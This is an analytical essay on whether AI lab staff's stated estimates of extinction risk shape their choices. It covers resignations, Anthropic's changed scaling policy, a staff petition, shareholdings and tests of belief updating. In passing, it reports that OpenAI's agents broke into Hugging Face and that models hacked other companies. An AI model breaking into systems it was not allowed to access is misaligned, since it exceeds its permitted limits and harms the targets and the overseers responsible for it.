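William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, hoped he would have resigned in the 1940s, as Rotblat did. His doubts grew when OpenAI drafted its Preparedness Framework, a policy for measuring dangerous capabilities. The highest risk level, "Critical", covered systems that could endanger humanity, but the first draft did not say whether OpenAI would release one. A senior executive asked staff whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release such a system. Saunders and several others argued that OpenAI should commit not to do so unless it could reduce the risk, and OpenAI added that commitment. The chief executive kept the final say on whether a system was safe enough.

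In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Saunders lost trust in the old board's ability to govern and in the good faith of the company's leaders. He also felt that people in power had ignored him when he proposed changes, and he eventually resigned.

He seems to have assumed that OpenAI would make dangerous decisions carefully, or that people like him could get it to. The events he describes are specific and came before he left, which supports his account. But he published his principles only after resigning, so they don't show what he expected when he joined. He now advises anyone in a race to build dangerous technology to write down in advance the conditions under which they would stop.

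Others left for similar reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He then founded a nonprofit that forecasts the course of AI. Jan Leike went to Anthropic after his dispute with OpenAI's leaders over priorities and computing power. Each destination suits the reason given for leaving. Leike objected to how one company treated safety, so a rival with better priorities could resolve his complaint.

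None of the three said he left because his estimate of the risk had risen. They came to think worse of OpenAI, which lowers r or raises h but can leave p unchanged. According to Saunders, many or all of those who spoke up against releasing Critical-risk systems have since left. If they were also more worried than their colleagues, their leaving lowered the average risk estimate at OpenAI, even if nobody who stayed changed their own.

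### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

The same premise stopped holding for many Anthropic employees in February 2026. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had committed to pause if it could not meet those requirements. On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) announced a third version without this unilateral commitment. According to Semafor, one executive explained the change by saying that such commitments made no sense if competitors were racing ahead.

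The number of employees who relied on the commitment is hard to establish. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi collects statements from several people who say that staff used it to justify working there. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the company had bound itself with the policy, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast. Ruben Bloom remembers employees defending their work in 2022 by saying that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. He says the policy became the new justification after Anthropic abandoned that idea.

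That succession of reasons would suggest rationalization only if the same people gave both, and Bloom doesn't name them. Habryka and Bloom are also critics recalling private conversations. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change from inside Anthropic, thought some people probably had relied on the commitment, but he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had made important decisions because of it.

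The clearest evidence from someone who stayed comes from Anthropic's Drake Thomas. He said the policy had definitely played some role in recruiting people who worried about safety, though earlier talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more. He felt something like grief for the original version and said he was one of the employees who had made it sound firmer than it was. He also thought the new version would reduce risk better, and recalled saying fairly openly for some time that he thought a unilateral pause was unlikely. If his memory is right, he had already discounted the commitment when he weighed up the job, so losing it gave him little reason to leave.

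Evan Hubinger is harder to judge. In 2023 he told a critic that Anthropic had committed to pause under very clear conditions, and he thought there was a substantial chance that those conditions would force it to pause. After the policy changed, he said people should give less weight to the theory behind such policies, because it had always depended on governments turning them into regulation, and that had become extremely unlikely. He stayed at Anthropic. Whether this counts against him depends on how much he originally chose to work there because of the policy and how much because of the alignment research he could do.

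The best record of quitting conditions set in advance comes from an employee who joined Anthropic in 2021. He wrote some down before he joined and others as new topics arose. The conditions he had made public before Anthropic updated its scaling policy included a severe or willful violation of the policy, losing trust in the leadership's integrity, and concluding that Anthropic was bad for the world on balance. He stayed after the update, on the grounds that updating a policy is different from violating it. He also thought the new version was a better response to weak government action and to competitors with minimal safety commitments.

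His decision is consistent with the wording of his list. A critic replied that most people had understood that a commitment not to do something did not include "unless we publicly change our mind first". A condition for leaving is more useful if it does not depend on the company's policy. "I will leave if the company trains a model above this level without these safeguards" would still apply after the company rewrote its policy, whereas a condition that refers to the policy would change with it.

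The public date of the change can also mislead. Thomas says that staff had been able to see near-final drafts for at least three months before the announcement on 24 February, and early discussion of such a change since January 2025. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic on 9 February. Futurism quotes his complaint that employees constantly face pressure "to set aside what matters most", but notes that he gave few specifics. He may have been reacting to the change or to something else entirely, but an investigator who considered only departures after the announcement would rule out the policy as his reason. Anyone who objected to the early drafts also had a year in which to leave without drawing attention.

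### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after only four months there, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He joined after the company had dropped its commitment, so that decision doesn't explain his resignation. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He quit because of that pressure and the growing difficulty of monitoring AI models. He also thought that excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes helped colleagues justify pushing ahead.

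Without a record of what he expected when he joined Anthropic in the spring, an investigator can't tell whether his four months there disproved an assumption he had made or confirmed doubts he brought from OpenAI.

Two colleagues agreed with much of what Coxon said and stayed. Hubinger backed Coxon's account of what staff believe, and in the same reply gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade. Nolan reports that he also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks wrote that developers carry on because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals. He said he does safety research at Anthropic because he hopes it will make an extinction-level outcome less likely.

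Their jobs, unlike their risk estimates, might explain why Coxon left and Hubinger and Marks stayed. Coxon researched pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and this work helps make models more capable. If he thought his work mostly added to the risk, leaving removed his h and gave up little r. By leaving, Hubinger and Marks would have given up whatever their safety research achieves. All three could therefore have acted consistently on the same p.

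Marks's premise is hard to disprove, since people can keep hoping that research will help even after many disappointing results. Hubinger's admission that there is no plan would give someone a reason to leave Anthropic if they joined because they believed it had one, but a reason to keep working if they joined to help find one.

Marks had also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, as had more than a thousand other lab employees, while only a handful have resigned publicly over the risk. An investigator who assumes everyone who stays is content with their employer would misclassify many of these signers.

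### What it would mean if senior staff are more worried

Marks gave no data for his remark that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Even a survey that confirmed it would not show that anyone's estimate had risen.

A survey can find that senior staff are more worried than newcomers even if the senior staff's own estimates have fallen since they joined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab's early recruits arrived with an average risk estimate of 40% and have since drifted down to 30%, while this year's recruits arrived at 15%. If the early recruits now hold most of the senior posts, the survey would show senior staff to be twice as worried as newcomers. This could easily happen at a company whose founders cared a great deal about safety and which later hired thousands of people for ordinary engineering jobs.

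Promotion can leave senior staff with higher risk estimates than junior staff even if early and late recruits don't differ. Imagine 100 people who join at the same time and never change their minds. Half put the risk at 10% and half at 30%. The company promotes 15 people from the 30% group and five from the 10% group, perhaps because more worried people care more about its mission or work on problems it considers important. The 20 senior staff then average 25%, and the 80 who remain junior average about 19%. The gap could widen if less worried people with good offers elsewhere leave before they reach senior posts.

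Senior staff may also have learned from evidence that junior staff don't see, or gradually become more worried because concern about extinction is part of how Anthropic's leaders see themselves. Marks leads a safety team, and the senior people he knows best may not be typical.

Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith had the impression that he was more worried than most of its leaders. This is compatible with Marks's remark, since the leaders could be more worried than their staff and still less worried than Carlsmith.

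To separate these explanations, a company would need to ask people for their risk estimates when it hires them and every year afterward, even if they leave. If learning is the cause, the estimates of people who gain access to sensitive results should rise more than those of colleagues hired in the same year for similar jobs. If promotion is the cause, people promoted to senior posts should already have had higher estimates than their colleagues when they were hired.

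### How many people leave anyway

Fortune (2026) counted at least five times since 2023 that staff at frontier labs had resigned prominently or issued a joint statement over safety, including Coxon's resignation. The count includes only cases that attracted attention, and it doesn't show how many people left for other reasons or how many with the same concerns stayed.

Ordinary turnover is much larger. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic could be because people who cared about safety were less happy at OpenAI, but it could also be due to differences in pay, management and workload.

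At 80% retention over two years, about 11% of staff leave each year. If 200 employees had counted on Anthropic's commitment to pause, we would expect about 20 of them to leave in the following year even if the commitment had stayed in place. To show that losing it made a difference, a study would have to compare them with colleagues who had never relied on it. Even if the loss doubled the yearly rate of leaving from 10% to 20%, the study would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A few well-known resignations, or a lack of them, therefore can't show whether the loss affected how many people left.

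Shares affect when people leave. Anthropic employees must stay six months before any of their shares vest, or become theirs to keep, and Coxon left after four. He gave up money he could have had by waiting, which makes his stated reason more credible. But he still owned shares in OpenAI, so the sacrifice was probably easier for him than for someone whose whole fortune depended on staying. Axios notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first and had presumably received their shares. A worried employee who waits for her shares to vest may seem to have lost faith in the company that month, even if she lost it a year earlier.

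Some reasons for leaving stay private because of exit agreements. OpenAI's old terms threatened departing staff with the loss of vested shares, sometimes worth millions of dollars, if they criticised the company. Saunders had originally planned to leave quietly even before he saw the terms, to avoid causing problems for colleagues who thought it worth staying. OpenAI has since taken steps to withdraw the terms, but some people who left while they applied probably had concerns that never became public.

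Most departures come with little or no explanation. VKTR reports that two other Anthropic employees, Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur, left in early 2026 to "start something new", which may be their full reason. At about the same time, Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher, left Anthropic to become OpenAI's Head of Preparedness, and warned publicly of extreme and even irrecoverable harm from AI. He made the reverse of Leike's move, presumably because he thought he could do more about the danger at OpenAI. A tally of safety researchers who left Anthropic that winter would not distinguish him from Sharma, who complained of pressure to abandon his values.

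Saunders's advice to write down stopping conditions suggests a way to get better data. An independent body could survey lab employees confidentially every year, asking which of their employer's policies they rely on and what would make them leave. After the next policy change, it could compare those who left with those who had said they would.

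## Whether the stated estimate guides the work a person does

Few lab employees resign over the risk, but all of them make smaller choices, such as which team to join, which offers to refuse and what to do with their money. Theory-of-change sorting requires that risk estimates influence such choices. If a researcher who puts the risk at 30% would have taken the same jobs had she put it at 3%, her estimate did not bring her to the lab, even if she wrote it down years before she applied.

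### The choice test

An investigator can compare people at one workplace to see whether their risk estimates predict the teams and projects they choose, the offers they turn down, where their money goes and what they commit to in public. Because they share an employer, its reputation and location can't explain differences in what they do.

Skill and pay can also influence what work a researcher does. A specialist in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model, will probably join a safety team whatever she thinks of the risk, and someone with debts may take the best-paid job. An investigator therefore needs to compare people who had similar training and job offers, using risk estimates they gave before choosing, since people on safety teams may have adopted their colleagues' views.

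Refused offers are especially useful evidence because the researcher gives something up by refusing. She may have joined a safety team just because the work looked interesting, but turning down another $200,000 a year to stay on it suggests that something else matters to her, and her risk estimate is a good candidate.

If estimates don't predict choices, they may still have influenced them, because the same estimate can support several jobs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has 100 researchers who put the risk at 30% and 100 who put it at 3%, and that half of each group works on safety. The estimate seems to make no difference. But the investigator has also asked everyone what would best protect humanity, and each group divides evenly between two answers:

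| Risk estimate | Share on safety work, among those who favour better alignment research | Share on safety work, among those who want the lab to stay ahead of careless rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 20% |
| 3% | 50% | 50% |

Worried researchers act on their theory of change, which leads some to join safety teams and others to make models more capable. Unworried researchers choose for other reasons. The estimate matters a great deal here, but nobody could see that without also asking about the researchers' theory of change. If the risk a job adds is proportional to p, as in one version of the earlier formula, the estimate does not affect the choice between jobs.

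Many employees may have no settled view to act on. An OpenAI employee wrote in an online discussion that most people see a job as just a job and care more about money, pleasant colleagues and their families than about where the technology is heading. The same person said that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI. If only one employee in ten acts on their estimate, and this raises the share of those employees who work on safety by 30 percentage points, the difference across the whole staff is 3 points. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 4,400 people in each group, and 4,400 is most of OpenAI's staff.

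### What mortgage managers did with their own homes

The economists Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) ran a test of this kind on bankers in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*. They asked whether managers in mortgage securitization, the business of pooling loans and selling investors claims on the repayments, foresaw the collapse of American house prices that began in 2007. Bad incentives would explain the managers' conduct if they had expected the crash and carried on, but otherwise their beliefs were part of the problem. Bonuses rewarded them for doing deals whatever they believed, so their work could not show whether they expected a crash. How they handled their own homes could show this, because a manager who expected a crash had every reason to protect her own money.

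The researchers drew 400 mid-level managers, mostly vice presidents and managing directors, from the attendance list of the industry's main conference in early 2006. They compared them with 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers outside real estate, whom they matched to the managers by age and place of work. The analysts were an important comparison because they worked for similar firms and their pay had also been rising. Public records showed when each person bought or sold a home between 2000 and 2010.

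Managers who foresaw the crash might have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, when the bubble was at its height. Timing a crash is difficult and moving house is expensive, so Cheng and colleagues also looked for a weaker sign, that managers avoided buying second homes or trading up to more expensive ones. These are the numbers of transactions per 100 homeowners:

| Transaction and year | Securitization managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
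|---|---|---|---|
| Sold without replacing, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Sold without replacing, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Sold without replacing, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Bought a second home or traded up, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Bought a second home or traded up, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Bought a second home or traded up, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The managers did not sell early, and they bought more than either comparison group. After allowing for age and owning several homes, Cheng and colleagues found that in 2005 the managers made 6.8 more of these purchases per 100 owners than the analysts. They made 3.7 more than the lawyers, but that difference was not statistically significant. The gap between managers and analysts was larger in Southern California, where the bubble was worse, than around New York, though the Californian comparison included only 52 people.

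A third test covered more complicated strategies, such as buying during the boom and selling near the top, by comparing each person's trades with keeping the homes they owned at the start of 2000. By the end of 2010 the managers' trading had cost them 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts' had. The 161 managers who worked for issuers did about 6 points worse than the 239 who worked for investors, although those at issuers would seem the most likely to have known what was in the loans. Managers at the firms whose shares fell furthest in the crisis, such as Lehman Brothers, also did worse than those at the firms that held up best.

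Someone might buy an expensive house in a bubble just to live in it, and large bonuses would make that easier. If the managers had known that the bonuses would end, they should have bought cheaper homes relative to their incomes, but they seem to have expected the good years to last. The average manager paid 3.4 times her income for a home during the boom, up from 3.2 before it, and the analysts' average rose by the same amount, from 2.9 to 3.1. In 2007 and 2008 the managers sold homes they had bought during the boom at a much higher rate than the other groups did. Cheng and colleagues link these sales to job losses, because managers who lost their jobs sold more often than analysts who lost theirs.

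The managers had not shifted the risk to their lenders either. Their typical loan stayed near 80% of the price, and they did not favour states where a lender cannot pursue a defaulting borrower's other assets. But Cheng and colleagues could not see whether any of them had bet against housing in the stock market. The managers were also not subprime borrowers, so their home purchases are weak evidence of what they thought about the riskiest loans. The study is still strong evidence against the idea that most of them privately expected a general crash.

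The study doesn't establish where the managers' optimism came from. People who were already optimistic about housing may have gone into securitization, or the work may have made them optimistic. The managers' home purchases were close to the analysts' in 2000 and 2001 and exceeded them in 2002, which would fit the second explanation. But rising pay would produce the same pattern, and some of the managers may not have worked in securitization in 2000.

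An AI researcher's choice of work, and what she gives up for it, are better evidence of her beliefs than her private finances. A banker who expects a crash can protect herself by selling her house, but a researcher who expects extinction can't protect herself by selling anything. She might save less for old age, but a 20% chance that her pension becomes worthless within ten years is equivalent to losing only about 2% a year from its return. Many people also save too little for other reasons.

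### Signing *Pacing the Frontier*

Public commitments are easier to observe. The largest by lab employees so far is *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 appeal to the US government. The copy that akrolsmir saved on its first day lists 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. The table sets the four largest groups against the LinkedIn staff counts that Andrew Trask used, which thezvi reproduces:

| Employer | First-day signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed | Employer's position |
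|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 | 9.6% | Endorsed it; chief executive signed |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 | 3.2% | Endorsed it |
| Google | 191 | 10,219 | 1.9% | No official statement at first |
| Meta | 62 | Not known | Not known | Chief executive argued against it |

Anthropic's share is about three times OpenAI's, which may reflect a difference in risk estimates. But Anthropic employees had little to lose by signing, since the company's leaders had signed too. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on the same day that both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the statement. Sam Altman also said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Some of the first signers probably signed before the endorsements appeared, though they may have known that their executives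 approved. Later signers certainly could have known, and the count had reached 1,324 by the time Simon Willison wrote about the statement.

For Meta employees, signing the statement could mean disagreeing with Mark Zuckerberg. Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026) reports that he opposed this approach on the day of the statement, calling talk of AI doom and centralised regulation the greater danger. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed anyway. Google's staff were in between. The company was silent at first, but two weeks before the statement the head of DeepMind had proposed a US-led body with the power to slow the industry.

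A signature can be stronger evidence of a high risk estimate where employees have more to lose by signing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12% of Anthropic employees with estimates above 20% signed, and 8% of the others did. A signature would then raise the odds that an employee's estimate was above 20% by a factor of only 1.5 (the Bayes factor). If the shares at Meta were 0.9% and 0.3%, the factor would be 3. An investigator would learn almost nothing from a missing signature at either company, because the great majority of worried employees would not have signed either. Some may never have received an invitation, and thezvi thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people.

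Signers also wanted different things, and a person could sign with an estimate of 1% or 90%. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, says they don't want a pause but would like to have the option. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the phrase "emerging risks" could refer to models that hack other companies, as OpenAI's had just done, or to machines that replace humanity.

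Signing did not require anyone to change jobs either. The signers include alignment researchers, recruiters and several people who listed their work at OpenAI as pretraining. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic less than two months after signing, while Evan Hubinger signed and stayed. To test whether people choose their work by their risk estimates, it would be better to compare the shares of safety and pretraining staff who signed than to compare companies. But many signers gave no job title, and nobody has published the size of each team.

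An earlier, more demanding statement came in October 2025 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from technology. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was scientific consensus that it would be safe and strong public support. More than 50,000 people signed, according to the AI Safety Newsletter, and some of them were lab employees. When a reader asked Joe Carlsmith why he hadn't signed, he said he was unsure about the condition on public support and might still sign. He put the risk in double digits at the time and later signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so it would have been wrong to take his missing signature as a sign of low concern.

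### Carlsmith's shares

Carlsmith had said he would accept shares in Anthropic, and one of the same readers asked why he was comfortable with this. The critic argued that someone who helps decide what Claude should be like ought to make sure he won't lose a fortune if he concludes that further training is unsafe. The critic thought that everyone with influence over risk assessment at AI companies should ideally sell their investments in AI, especially shares in their own company, because their decisions affect those most.

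An Anthropic employee replied that his shares hardly affected his decisions. He said he did not notice himself thinking about them when he argued inside the company for things that would cost it money. Another reader objected that people are often unaware of what influences them, and the employee granted that outsiders had no reason to take his word for it. He thought his colleagues, his secure and prestigious job and the pleasure of being an insider all influenced his judgment more than the shares did. If he is right, refusing shares would remove only a small part of the bias, and staff at organisations that expect doom face much the same pressure from their colleagues.

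Carlsmith accepted more of the criticism. He agreed that people with shares may lose a lot of money by choosing safety over commercial success, and that this could distort how they judge the evidence and what they decide. But the amount was too large for him to turn down casually. He wanted the money partly to donate and partly for himself, including for security, freedom in his later career and his family. He planned to keep the shares for the time being and give them up if he later decided he should. He was also unsure what rule would be best for everyone, because if only safety staff had to refuse shares, they would earn much less than colleagues who make models more capable, and fewer good researchers would choose safety.

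Taking shares is compatible with a high risk estimate. The shares are worthless if everyone dies but could be very valuable otherwise, so someone who puts the risk at 30% has nearly as much reason to want them as someone who puts it at 3%. The conflict arises when slowing down would reduce the shares' value. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an employee owns $5 million in shares, and that a delay would cut their value by a fifth and lower the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. If she would pay $100,000 to reduce her own chance of dying by that much, the delay leaves her $900,000 worse off, counting only her own interests. This gives her a reason to oppose the delay even if she fully believes in the danger.

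Giving shares away does not remove the motive to oppose a delay. Another employee said he had made a legally binding pledge to donate half his shares, and that Anthropic adds three dollars for each one that relatively early staff give, on up to half their shares. If the employee in the example pledged $2.5 million, charities would stand to receive $10 million, and a delay that cut the share price by a fifth would cost them $2 million. She would then have reason to oppose the delay for the charities' sake, as well as to protect the value of the shares she kept.

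Some commenters thought that owning shares in their employer could make a researcher's warning more persuasive. Colleagues may listen more readily to someone who stands to lose money along with them. This works badly with the public, because many people assume that talk of extinction is good for business.

An investigator could measure the effect of shares by comparing employees whose holdings differ for reasons they did not choose. Two researchers with similar jobs may own shares worth very different amounts because one joined shortly before the company's valuation jumped. If both gave the same answers when they were hired, but the wealthier one is later less willing to support a costly delay, the shares are a likely cause. The investigator should ask about both the delay and the risk, since the money may affect only one of the answers.

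### Keeping the estimate and changing another belief

A person can justify a job without lowering p, her risk estimate. She can keep saying 50% and decide that others will build the technology anyway, or that her company is better than its rivals. The first belief reduces h, the risk her work adds, and the second raises r, the share of the risk it removes. An investigator who tracked only p would see a stable estimate and miss the rationalization.

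The effect can be large. Let q be the probability that a rival would soon do the same work if her company did not, and suppose that the work adds four millionths of risk when nobody else would do it. Then:

h = (1 − q) × 4

Suppose p = 0.5 and r = 5, as in the earlier example (all the numbers here are invented). The lab job is then worth 2.5 − h, and work outside the labs is worth 1.0. If q = 0.5, the lab job is worth 0.5, so she should leave. If q = 0.9, it is worth 2.1, so she should stay, even though the danger itself is the same.

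Lab staff rely heavily on these beliefs when they explain their work. Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else may build it otherwise. He also felt worse about the future when he imagined the industry without Anthropic, but warned that one should consider what its staff would be doing instead. When an interviewer asked Holden Karnofsky at what level of capability Anthropic would halt development, he declined to speak for the company and described what he would do if he ran one like it. In uncertain cases, he said, his decision would depend on what a pause could achieve, including whether rivals would follow or just laugh and carry on. Two people with identical risk estimates could therefore reach opposite decisions if they disagreed about what a pause could achieve.

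*Pacing the Frontier* includes a version of the same belief, that competition keeps each company from slowing down alone. This may well be true, but it also allows a signer to treat the danger as serious, leave the solution to governments and keep working as before.

An investigator could test the belief that others will build it anyway by asking employees each year how long a rival would take to match their company's next model if the company delayed it by six months. The investigator could then compare these forecasts with what happened during real interruptions. In 2026, export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for several weeks, as Nolan notes, and Altman said that OpenAI had paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Neither case is a clean test, because a short interruption reveals little about a long one. But if rivals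 consistently took longer to catch up than staff had forecast, the staff would have been underestimating their own contribution to the race.

Another way to test a researcher's stated reason is to ask what they would do if its premise no longer held. Someone who works on more capable models only because others would do so anyway should be willing to stop once the others have verifiably stopped. If governments reach an agreement and that researcher then raises a new objection to it, the earlier reason was probably not the real one.

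Suppose the staff of three AI companies each give their own employer a 70% chance of being the most responsible of the three. Those probabilities add up to 210% instead of 100%, so at least some of the staff are overconfident. They may be rationalizing their choice of employer, but honest differences of opinion would produce the same total, because people tend to apply to the company they already admire. To distinguish between these explanations, an investigator would need people's ratings of every lab from before they applied and again a year or two after they arrived, as well as ratings from people who considered the same jobs and went elsewhere.

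Ratings of responsibility are vague, so it would help to ask about conduct that outsiders can check. Staff at each lab could forecast whether their own company and its rivals will publish safety tests before releasing a model, or keep a stated commitment for another year. If, for example, employees gave their own company an 80% chance of keeping its commitments and rivals 50%, and each company kept 60% of them over several years, the employees would have been 20 points too generous to their own company and 10 points too harsh on rivals. If new recruits start with a smaller error and it grows with time in the job, the workplace is the more likely source of the error.

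People outside the labs can do the same thing in reverse. A campaigner may keep her estimate at 50% but come to believe that safety teams at labs achieve nothing, which makes r at a lab zero and her own choice look better. She should also have to make a forecast, such as how many lab-invented safety methods independent researchers will still consider useful in two years.

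## Telling rationalization from learning and from guarded speech

A belief that changes after someone takes a job may have changed for good reasons. Suppose surveys showed that people who join a lab lower their stated risk estimates from 30% to 20% within two years. They may have learned from reassuring evidence, or they may have rationalized to feel better about their work. They may also still privately believe 30%, which would make the lower figure guarded speech. Guarded speech means stating an estimate that differs from one's private one, or staying silent, because of the employer or the audience.

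### Changes a person should not be able to foresee

A rational person cannot expect their risk estimate to move in a particular direction. Someone at 30% who expects their estimate to fall to 20% by next year should lower it to 20% now, because whatever they expect to convince them by then is already a reason to be convinced. More exactly, today's estimate should equal the average of the estimates the person might hold later, weighted by how likely each is.

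Carlsmith applied this rule to AI risk in a 2023 essay, while he was still at Open Philanthropy. He had noticed that many people became much more worried whenever a better model came out, even though they could have predicted the improvement. The rule limits how often this should happen. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should see at most a 50% chance that their estimate will ever reach 2%, and at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 10%.

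A well-reasoned risk estimate can still be more likely to rise than to fall, as long as the expected change is zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher sees an 80% chance that companies will build human-level AI by 2040, a 10% chance of catastrophe if they do, and no danger otherwise. Her estimate of the risk of catastrophe is therefore 8%. There is an 80% chance that it will rise to 10% when the technology arrives, and a 20% chance that it will fall to zero because the technology hasn't arrived by 2040, so the average stays at 8%. A lab employee who becomes slightly more worried each year may therefore be reasoning well.

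An investigator could ask recruits, before their first day, what they expect their risk estimate to be in a year. A recruit whose estimate is 30% now but who expects it to be 20% should explain why. If she thinks the lab will show her good evidence that the danger is smaller, she should lower her estimate now. If she thinks pressure from colleagues will lower it, she should stay at 30% and distrust the change when it comes.

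A whole cohort's risk estimates can shift together without anyone reasoning badly. For example, 50 people might join a lab in the same year, each with an estimate of 30%, just before it tries a new alignment method that has an even chance of working. If the method works, they will all lower their estimates to 20%, and if it fails, they will all raise them to 40%. If it does work, the 50 drops count as only one observation, because the same result caused them all.

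The investigator therefore needs several cohorts that lived through different news. If each cohort's estimates were equally likely to rise or fall by ten points, five cohorts in a row would all fall only 1 time in 32. But suppose each year brings a 90% chance of mildly reassuring news that lowers estimates by five points, and a 10% chance of an alarming discovery that raises them by 45. The expected change is still zero, yet five cohorts in a row would all fall 59% of the time, so a run of small falls is weak evidence of rationalization if everyone had allowed for a large rise.

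Later recruits can also learn from what happened to earlier ones. Once recruits know that people typically join a lab with a risk estimate of 30% and later lower it to 20%, a newcomer who trusts her predecessors' judgment has reason to start at 20%. If recruits know this history and still arrive at 30% before dropping to 20%, the drop is harder to attribute to evidence.

All of this requires asking about the same outcome each time. An estimate for "the next ten years" covers a different decade every year, so it can rise predictably as powerful AI gets closer. An estimate for the period up to 2100 doesn't have this problem.

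### Comparing movement with uncertainty

If someone becomes calmer on joining a lab and equally more worried on leaving, the two changes cancel out, so averaging changes in risk estimates would miss them. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) offers a test that would catch this pattern. It is based on the principle that people who keep changing their minds for good reasons should, on average, become more certain.

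The test uses two quantities. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a person's estimate, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational person:

expected movement = expected fall in p(1 − p)

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin. Before the tosses, an observer puts the chance of two heads at 25%, so her uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If she sees heads and then tails, her estimate goes from 25% to 50% to 0%, a movement of 0.3125. If the first toss is tails, her estimate drops straight to 0%, a movement of 0.0625. Averaged over the four possible sequences, movement is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty that the tosses removed.

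Now suppose a researcher's risk estimate falls from 30% to 15% when she joins a lab and returns to 30% when she leaves. Her movement is 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045, but her uncertainty has not fallen, since it was 0.21 at both the start and the end.

One such person doesn't prove rationalization, because she may have seen good evidence in one direction and then good evidence in the other. Under the simplest of Augenblick and Rabin's limits, a rational person who starts at 30% has at most a 5% chance of a total movement of 4.2 or more. She would have to go back and forth between the two jobs more than 90 times to reach 4.2.

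An average over many people is more useful. Augenblick and Rabin suggest running their main statistical test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3, which would take about 67 people who each made the same round trip. Those people should also have joined and left at different times, because if they all left in the month a frightening model came out, they would again amount to little more than one observation.

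Careless answers can also produce excess movement. If a person's private estimate never changes but her answers vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 points, each change between surveys adds about 0.02 on average. Three surveys include two such changes, which add about 0.04, nearly as much as a move from 30% to 15% and back. The investigator could measure this noise by asking the same people twice within a few weeks when nothing important happens in between.

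Even people with no job at stake fail the test. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 volunteers who had forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Some people consistently showed more excess movement than others. Among those who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with that in the second half. An excess of 20% among lab staff would therefore be ordinary, and an investigator would need to look for a larger one, or for an increase in the same people after they join.

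People can change their estimates by the wrong amount without rationalizing, and a common cause is misjudging how strong a piece of evidence is. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Working at a lab presumably provides plenty of weak evidence, such as promising results that fail to replicate days later. Researchers' estimates could therefore swing too much even if none of them cared whether their job was justified.

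For drift in one direction, the average change is the better measure. A fall from 30% to 15% that never reverses has a movement of 0.0225, while uncertainty falls by 0.0825, so the formula would show too little movement instead of too much. This is because the movement test detects a tendency to move toward or away from 50%. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, people started at 60% when the evidence justified 50%, then reasoned correctly. With 100 simulated people, a test of the average change detected the mistake 52% of the time, while the movement test detected it 6% of the time, about what chance would produce.

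Neither test can show that someone has looked at the right evidence. An employee could avoid every report from the team that looks for dangerous behaviour in models and still pass by responding perfectly to all the other evidence. To find out whether she is missing something, the investigator has to look at the evidence itself.

### Whether there was anything to learn

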